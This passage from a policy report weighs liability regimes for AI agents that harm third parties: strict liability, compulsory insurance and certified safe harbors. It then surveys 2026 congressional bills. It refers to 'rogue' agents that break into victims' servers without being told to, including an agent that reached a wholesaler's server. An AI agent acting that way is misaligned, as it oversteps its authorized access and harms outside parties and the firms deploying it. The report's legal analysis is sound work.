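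| Strict liability for hosts and users | The firm, or the host if the firm cannot pay | The host, or the victim if there is no host |
| Strict liability for developers, negligence for deployers | The developer | The developer |
| Negligence with compulsory insurance | The victim | The insurer, up to the policy limit |
| Safe harbor for certified practice | The victim | The victim |

#### Strict liability for developers

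One approach would make a developer pay for harm its model caused even if the developer had been careful, but make a deployer pay only if it had been careless. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares frontier AI development to blasting and wants developers to pay for the damage. Desai, in *‘Strict liability’*, argues that such a rule would shift risk from the public to companies that stand to make fortunes.

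If a small firm could not pay damages, the developer would have to. The developer could try to recover part of the money from a careless deployer, and would probably charge all its customers slightly more. That is a sensible way to spread a cost that no small firm can predict.

The approach has two weaknesses. First, a developer cannot see whether a customer's firewall is open, so the law would have to decide how much of the harm came from the model. Second, the approach may fail for open-weight models, because the victim may be unable to collect from a foreign developer, and the firm using the model may have removed the developer's safeguards. The victim would then be left with a negligence claim against a firm that has no money.

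"Strict" liability can also be less strict than it sounds if legislators simply treat AI models as products. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* explains that the 1998 Restatement on products liability adopted a test for defective designs that weighs risks against usefulness, much as negligence does.

#### Compulsory insurance

A law could require anyone running an attacking agent to carry liability insurance, as most states require of drivers. An insurer would then pay when a small firm could not. If liability still required negligence, the policy would pay nothing to someone harmed by a careful firm's agent.

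The policy limit greatly affects how much of the total loss insurance covers. In the earlier example, one harmful run in 100 costs $34 million and the others cost $60,000 each. A $1 million policy would fully cover 99 of those 100 runs but only about 17% of the total loss.

Uncertainty about the rate of harm would also make the premium hard to set. If the invented firm had egress control and were strictly liable, its expected claims on that policy would be about $590 a year at the rate in Anthropic's reviewed runs and about $11,400 at the highest rate in the earlier table. An insurer that could not tell which rate applied might refuse to sell the policy, and the requirement would then effectively bar small firms from running capable agents.

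Lior's list of insurance's drawbacks includes moral hazard (insured people take less care) and adverse selection (the riskiest customers are the most eager to buy). Making insurance compulsory helps with adverse selection, but the requirement would be difficult to enforce because nobody registers a downloaded model the way a driver registers a car. An insurer could reduce moral hazard by requiring a default-deny list and checking that the firm uses it.

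#### A safe harbor for certified practice

Legislators could create a safe harbor for firms that run agents, modeled on the existing ones for data security. A firm that passed an inspection of its containment and monitoring would be protected from negligence claims. Small firms would get a clear list of requirements and a good reason to meet them.

This certainty would leave victims to bear their own losses, even when the certified firm could afford to compensate them. Certification may also be weak evidence that a firm took care during a particular run. Beacon, the charity-software supplier, held two security certifications when attackers broke in. A better version would presume that a certified firm had been careful, but let the victim show that it had skipped the precautions during the run in question. It could also require certified firms to carry insurance, so that an insurer could pay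 victims who rebutted the presumption.

The RISE Act, a 2025 Senate proposal, would give AI developers a safe harbor if they disclose information about their models, while doctors, lawyers and other professionals who use AI would keep their existing duties of care, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*. If a small professional practice were sued, the safe harbor could remove the developer, the best-funded defendant, from the case and leave the practice to pay.

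### Proposals in Congress

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe, and that experts doubt that current law covers rogue agents. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expects conflict over who pays. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) proposes three changes to make AI companies answer for what their systems do.

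#### The Hawley and Murphy bill

The AI Agent Accountability Act is the federal proposal that matters most to small deployers. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that at a hearing on September 30, 2026, senators of both parties called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models. Senator Josh Hawley's plan would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). At the same hearing, the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy had introduced their bill by October 1.

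It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, explains that the current version fits agents badly because prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized, and nobody at the AI companies told their agents to attack those victims. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer Johnson interviewed, argues that after several incidents companies can no longer deny knowledge. That argument is weaker against a small deployer, which may know that agents sometimes stray without knowing that its own agent is inside the wholesaler's server.

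The bill has different tests for developers and operators. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to use reasonable safeguards. This test is close to negligence. The test for operators combines knowledge with recklessness, which usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk.

Small deployers are covered, but one that was merely careless might not be liable. The dental-software company could say it never thought about the old address. A firm that had read about the summer's incidents and still left an unfiltered agent on an open connection would be more likely to be held liable. If the firm could not pay, its victim could claim only against the developer, and only if the developer had also failed to use reasonable safeguards. Neither test is strict liability, so the careful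 testing firm would owe nothing.

#### The SAFE AI Act draft

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft with one Republican backer. The act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

This resembles the first middle position because it targets developers and leaves small deployers under state negligence law. It could help a victim when the deployer has no money. But in the wholesaler's case, the developer would probably argue that the agent did what its user asked and used an address from the user's own file.

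#### Other drafts and bills

Most of the remaining proposals concern developers:

- **CLAIM Act.** Representative Lori Trahan's draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported on October 7. It does not appear to target small deployers.
- **AI LEAD Act.** Senator Josh Hawley's office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* says that this 2025 bill would classify AI systems as products. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) quotes its standard for developers, which is a failure to use reasonable care. The bill also reaches deployers that substantially modify a system or intentionally misuse it, which could include a small firm that strips out a model's safeguards.
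- **Blackburn draft.** Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft from March 2026 would create broad new liability for both developers and deployers, according to Mondaq's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. It could therefore reach small organizations. She had not formally introduced it when Mondaq wrote.
- **Great American AI Act.** McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) says that this June discussion draft is mainly for frontier developers and that its requirements would not apply to most companies using AI.
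- **Stop Rogue AI Act.** This House bill from September would direct NIST to publish standards and best practices for securing agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). It could affect small deployers indirectly, since claimants could cite the standards.

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and a member would have to reintroduce it.
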